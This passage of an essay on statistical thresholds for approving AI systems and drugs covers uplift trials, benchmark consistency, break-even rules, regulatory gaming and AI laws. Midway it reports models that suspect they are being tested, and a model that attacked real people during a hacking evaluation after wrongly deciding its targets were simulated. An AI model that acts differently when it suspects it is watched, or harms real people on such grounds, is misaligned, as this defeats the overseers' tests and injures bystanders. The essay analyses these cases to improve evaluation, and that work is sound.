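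Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The largest difference in AI's favor was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, but even this could be due to chance. People with AI tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial had too few successes to be conclusive. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it, which would have given 90% power with about 75 people per group. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the usual formula, 90% power to detect a doubling would require about 440 people per group.

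The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, but AI could still have doubled the success rate. The trial tested the null hypothesis that AI doesn't help, whereas a regulator would want the developer to rule out a dangerous amount of help. This result would fail the FDA's first ceiling for diabetes drugs, a ratio of 1.8, because the interval extends above it.

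Hong and colleagues later analyzed all the tasks together and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this method after low success rates had weakened the planned analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result would have been with enough successes.

The result is also out of date, because the participants used models from mid-2025. Many had trouble getting good help from the models, and about 40% never uploaded a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case, because both the models and people's skill in using them will improve.

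### Asking more than once

Testers often send each prompt once and treat the answer as typical. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests the assumption that a model that answers a question correctly will do so again, even when the question changes slightly. The benchmark has 544 prompts, in groups of four similar ones, on tasks most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture.

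The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and groups of similar prompts, the average for these five fell to 86%. Each of the five got at least one right answer in every group, so the failures came from inconsistency rather than a complete lack of ability.

The researchers built the benchmark from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these percentages are not failure rates for ordinary use. They still show how much a result depends on whether a case is a single answer or a repeated task. A limit on failures per use covers single answers, but a company that relies on a model to do the same job every day needs to know how likely the model is to do it without ever failing.

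Reported rates of harmful answers have the same ambiguity. In 2023, Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model had given a response worse than a standard refusal for 4 of 328 test prompts, or 1.2%. But as Kaur points out, the company had collected five responses to each prompt. Depending on how many of the responses to those four prompts were harmful, the failure rate per response could be from 0.24% to 1.2%.

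### Models that suspect a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

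Suppose a model is always careful when it suspects a test and rarely suspects one in real use. A tester runs 29,956 cases without a failure, but the model suspected a test in 96% of them. Only the other 1,200 or so cases provide evidence about real use, and they support a limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 10,000. Even this is optimistic, because the cases that raised no suspicion may not be typical, and a model may be suspicious without mentioning it.

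Anthropic has used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for unstated suspicion that it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema reports that the company linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts from its audit of Mythos 5.2. The figures for three other recent Claude models were between 32% and 36%. The essay's main complaint is that Anthropic published almost nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a regulator can't correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

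The effect can go in either direction. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, an earlier model called Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

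A model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation could do harm in real use that it would otherwise avoid. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model seemed to think the situation was not real. There is no similar reason to trust good behavior from a model that suspected it was being tested.

### Would the tests catch a dangerous model?

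In October 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that covered misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. That part concluded that, as of July 2026, the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. But it based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and less on their training or Anthropic's safeguards. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. METR had also seen examples that the public version left out, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

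In Kaur's terms, METR doubted that q₁ was high enough. If a dangerous model would probably have produced the same reassuring results, those results are weak evidence of safety, however many tests the company ran. The argument from limited abilities doesn't depend on q₁ in the same way, but the company has to make it again for each more capable model.

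## Choosing the threshold

Anthropic and METR both judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low, but a regulator still has to decide whether that is low enough. No guarantee can settle this, because guarantees, tests and proofs all compare a system with a requirement that someone has already chosen. In a PAC guarantee, for example, the user supplies the permitted error ε. Accepting missed cases in about 3% of uses of IDx-DR can be as reasonable as aviation's one-in-a-billion target, because a later screening may catch a missed eye disease, whereas a plane crash is irreversible.

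### The break-even rule

Suppose a regulator reviews AI tools that decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. Compared with current practice, a good tool saves 30 lives a year and a bad one costs 90. If q is the probability that a tool is bad, approving it does more good than harm when

(1 − q) × 30 > q × 90,

which means that q is below 30/(30 + 90), or 25%. With benefit B and harm H, the limit is B/(B + H). A regulator who thinks that a death caused by a machine counts twice as much as a death it fails to prevent would double H, and the limit would fall to 14%.

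The same reasoning gives a limit on the chance of false approval, α. Let π be the share of submitted tools that are bad, and w the test's power. Testing and approving does more good than rejecting every tool if

α < w × ((1 − π)/π) × (B/H).

With 90% power and half of all submissions bad, α can be as high as 30%. If 90% of submissions are bad, α has to be below 3.3%, and the usual 5% would do more harm than good. At 5%, the regulator would approve on average 4.5 bad tools out of every 100 submitted, causing 405 deaths a year, and 9 good ones, preventing 270.

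This is the highest α the regulator can tolerate, but it is usually not the best one. The regulator can do better by applying the break-even rule to each result separately, approving a tool only if its own test result brings the probability that it is bad below 25%.

### The best significance level for a drug trial

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) applies this reasoning to the 2.5% significance level standard in drug trials. It estimates that the best level is 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer drugs and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer drugs.

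The working-paper version, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), explains the method. The harm from approving a useless drug is its side effects, and the harm from rejecting a good one is the disease it would have treated. Montazerhodjat and Lo score both from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death), based on American data about deaths and disability, and give side effects a score of 0.07 for every drug.

The trial also does harm. Some participants take a useless drug, and every extra participant delays a good drug for everyone else. Adding 1,000 patients to each group does 4% as much harm as rejecting a good drug. The method sets the number of patients and the significance level together to minimize total expected harm.

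| Disease | Severity | Patients per group | Best significance level | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 98.8% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 98.7% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% | 98.5% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% | 98.4% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% | 98.2% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 98.2% |
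| *Conventional trial* | | 1,345 | 2.5% | 90.0% |

The best level is above 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases in the analysis. For pancreatic cancer, rejecting a good drug does about ten times as much harm as approving a useless one. The method would therefore approve a drug even if its trial result were almost ten times as likely for a useless drug as for a good one.

The figure for prostate cancer is low for a different reason. The two errors are about equally harmful there (0.07 and 0.05), but so many men have the disease that a very large trial is worthwhile, and a large trial can make both errors rare.

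Montazerhodjat and Lo also run the calculation in reverse to find the disease for which a conventional trial with 90% power would be ideal. It would affect about 17,500 Americans and have a severity of 0.02, less than a third of the harm from side effects.

The percentages depend on disputable assumptions. The analysis assumes that every drug has a 50% chance of working before the trial. If the chance were 10%, the best level with the same number of patients would be about 8.5% for pancreatic cancer and 0.3% for prostate cancer. Using one figure for all side effects is also doubtful, since many cancer drugs are far more toxic than an average medicine. If the side effects of a pancreatic cancer drug were five times as bad, the best level would be about 12%. Either change leaves the best level for pancreatic cancer well above 2.5%, so the analysis supports treating diseases differently more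 strongly than it supports any particular number.

Regulators have been slow to abandon a fixed error rate. In the FDA's guidance on Bayesian methods, the first approach to trial design is still to calibrate the trial to its type I error rate, according to the blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026).

### Applicants who gamble

The break-even rule treats the share of bad submissions as fixed. But companies decide what to submit, and an easier test encourages them to submit worse products. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) raises this objection to the analysis by Isakov and colleagues.

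Their example is a company that *knows* its drug is useless. A trial costs $10 million, and a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval is worth $100 million, the company can expect to lose money:

0.05 × $100 million − $10 million = −$5 million.

If approval is worth $1 billion, the company can expect to gain $40 million from the gamble. Suppose there are 20 useless drugs for every good one, good drugs pass 80% of the time, and every company enters its drug in the trial. Then 56% of approved drugs are useless, even though the same trial kept useless drugs out when approval was worth less.

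To make the gamble unprofitable, the regulator needs

α ≤ cost of the trial / profit from approval.

That allows a level of 10% for the $100 million drug but only 1% for the $1 billion drug. Bates and colleagues apply the formula to three simplified versions of the FDA's requirements, assuming the trials cost $50 million in total. The table shows what a company can expect to earn from a drug it knows is useless.

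| Evidence required | Chance that a useless drug passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in two trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| Success in one trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

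The last row is looser than the FDA's usual practice, although the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one. With a single trial at the ordinary 2.5% level, also costing $50 million, the gamble would be profitable for any drug worth more than $2 billion. At the 27.9% level for pancreatic cancer, it would be profitable for any drug worth more than about $180 million. The level that is best for patients given the drugs companies submit today may therefore be far too lenient once companies respond to it.

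In practice, companies have other reasons not to gamble. Bates and colleagues mention lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation, and insurers who refuse to pay much for a drug with weak evidence. An earlier analysis by Aleksey Tetenov, which used more typical trial costs and profits, found that a level of up to 15% would deter gambling on an average drug.

However, companies rarely know that a drug is useless, and even a small chance that it works can make a trial worth running. Suppose the regulator in the $1 billion example lowers α to 0.5%, and a company believes its drug has a 1-in-100 chance of working. If drugs that work still pass 80% of the time, the company can expect to gain about $3 million by running the trial. Of the drugs approved after such trials, 38% would be useless. The formula is therefore a minimum requirement, and a regulator may need a stricter test.

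Bates and colleagues also propose a rule that doesn't require knowing how much approval is worth. The regulator would limit a company's profit to the cost of its trial multiplied by a score for the evidence, like the gambling score in the brake-disc test. A score of 20 would let the company earn up to 20 times what it spent on the trial. The average score of a useless product is at most 1, so a company can't expect to profit from one. This would be a radical change for the FDA, which doesn't limit profits. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) lists several extensions of the theory, including ones for companies that dislike risk and for regulators who deal with many different companies.

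The problem could be worse for AI, because software tests can be cheap compared with the market for the product. Suppose checking one case costs $10, approval is worth $100 million, and a system just misses the threshold by failing in exactly 1 of 10,000 uses. The system has a 5% chance of passing the test of 29,956 cases, so an attempt is worth $5 million on average. An attempt costs only about $95,000 on average, because the developer can stop at the first failure.

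Requiring about 69,000 clean cases would remove the incentive. The chance of passing would fall to 0.1%, and an attempt would cost about as much as its expected payoff. Repeated attempts wouldn't be profitable on average either. The stricter test is only 2.3 times as long, but it would reject more good systems.

### What AI laws fix

As of December 2026, the main AI laws in Europe, California and New York contain several numbers, but none is a maximum failure rate.

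Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and requires providers to declare that level in the instructions for use. TÜV AUSTRIA's researchers criticized the draft for not setting a testable standard for accuracy. Another article requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable" and also sets no number. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

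The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these models, published in July 2025, describes how a company can meet the duties. A company that signs it must define measurable *risk tiers* based on what a model can do, and may also include estimates of risk in them. It must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and it must leave a safety margin. The company chooses the acceptable level of risk.

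California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability for such an incident.

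The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 came closer to a safety threshold. It banned the release of a model if that would create an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to replace much of it with rules modeled on California's. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

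| Rule | Number or standard | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | "Appropriate" accuracy | Sets a duty without a number |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^25 operations | Triggers duties |
| EU Code of Practice | Tiers chosen by the company | Sets the company's own limits, mainly on capabilities |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Triggers duties |
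| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Defines the size of the harm |

The American definitions lack a probability. SB 53, for example, specifies only a harm, whereas British nuclear regulation specifies both. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that British regulators consider a nuclear plant's risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

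### Compute as a stand-in for risk

Legislators chose the number of training operations, or *compute*, because it is easy to measure and developers can predict it before training starts. Compute is related to risk only indirectly. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, which can do more harm.

Anthropic's recent models show how weak the first of these links has become. On December 4, 2026, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published a statement on measuring AI progress. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that set new performance records, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He attributed this to better algorithms.

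In a forum post, backslashN (2026) notes a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which also counts toward California's limit. So most of these models are not "frontier models" under SB 53, even though some were among the best in the world when they came out. Anthropic itself probably still falls under the law. A reply to the post points out that the claim covers only "most" models, so the company's largest may have used more than 10^26 operations, and one such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. But the duties for each new frontier model, such as publishing a report on it, would not cover the smaller ones.

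The EU's limit is ten times lower and probably still covers many of them, but it has the same weakness. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a capability that once took 10^26 operations would take about 4 × 10^24 after three years, which is below the EU's limit too. Lawmakers can lower the limits, and SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. But a lower limit would also cover more harmless models.

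Pretraining loss, a model's next-token loss before later training, is another candidate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies agree on limits based partly on this loss, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed shared measures but pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

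Radar Digital reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Anthropic would instead combine tests of what finished models can do, how well they can escape monitoring, and how much they contribute to building their successors. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal work.

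Koessler and colleagues had already argued in 2024 that compute should serve only as a first filter, to identify models that need closer examination. A crude filter is acceptable if it catches too many models, because the closer examination will clear the safe ones, but California's filter now catches too few.

### Explicit limits on risk

Koessler and colleagues distinguish compute thresholds from two other kinds. A *capability threshold* is a limit on what a model can do before its developer has to add safeguards, and leading AI companies already use them. A *risk threshold* is a limit on how likely a given harm is allowed to be. For example, a model might be allowed to raise the yearly probability of a certain kind of cyberattack by at most a set number of percentage points.

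"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" recommends using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. In a hypothetical example, a regulator allows a model to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Analysts estimate that 200 people a year would attempt such an attack. Dividing the allowed risk by 200 gives the capability threshold: without safeguards, the model can raise each person's chance of success by at most 1 in 2 million. If a new model raises that chance by 1 in 100,000, which is 20 times the threshold, the developer needs safeguards that stop at least 95% of the attempts.

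Without the first number, a company can't tell whether its capability threshold is too strict or too lax. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies mostly ask whether a capability *could* lead to a catastrophe, and pay less attention to how likely that is. Risk thresholds would also let companies compare different dangers in the same units, so they don't spend heavily on a small risk and neglect a larger one. And a company that commits to a limit in advance can't decide afterward that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

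The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. In the example, the model's risk with safeguards would be ten times the limit if 2,000 people a year attempted an attack instead of 200, and a tenth of the limit if only 20 did. Evidence about a model's effect on each person's chance of success is also weak. The trial with 153 novices measured only part of this effect, and the top of its range for the ratio of success rates with and without AI was eleven times the bottom.

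A threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates, and uncertain estimates are easy to bias downward. Koessler and colleagues suggest having outside assessors each estimate only one step, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily manipulate the final estimate.

Other industries offer little help in choosing the number. Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in a million a year, apparently because they copied one another. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits that Koessler and colleagues cite range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. Few regulators have weighed costs and benefits systematically. Maritime regulators tried to, by calculating how much benefit aviation provides for each death and applying the same ratio to ships. They measured benefit by company revenue, which would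 work poorly for AI because the value of a scientific discovery may not appear in anyone's revenue.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. They also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the thresholds. Companies already accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, so if regulators don't set a number, companies decide how much risk to accept.

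This is a good argument for stating a limit now, since deciding how much risk to accept doesn't require knowing how risky a particular model is. It is a weaker argument for requiring models to meet the limit before approval, because the result could depend on how the regulator combines conflicting estimates. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. Four assessors put a model's risk at 1 in a million, and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is far below the limit, but the average is about 1 in 5,000, twice the limit. The break-even rule uses the average, because it weighs each harm by its probability, so the fifth assessor's estimate would decide the outcome. A company that chose its own assessors would have an incentive to leave that person out.
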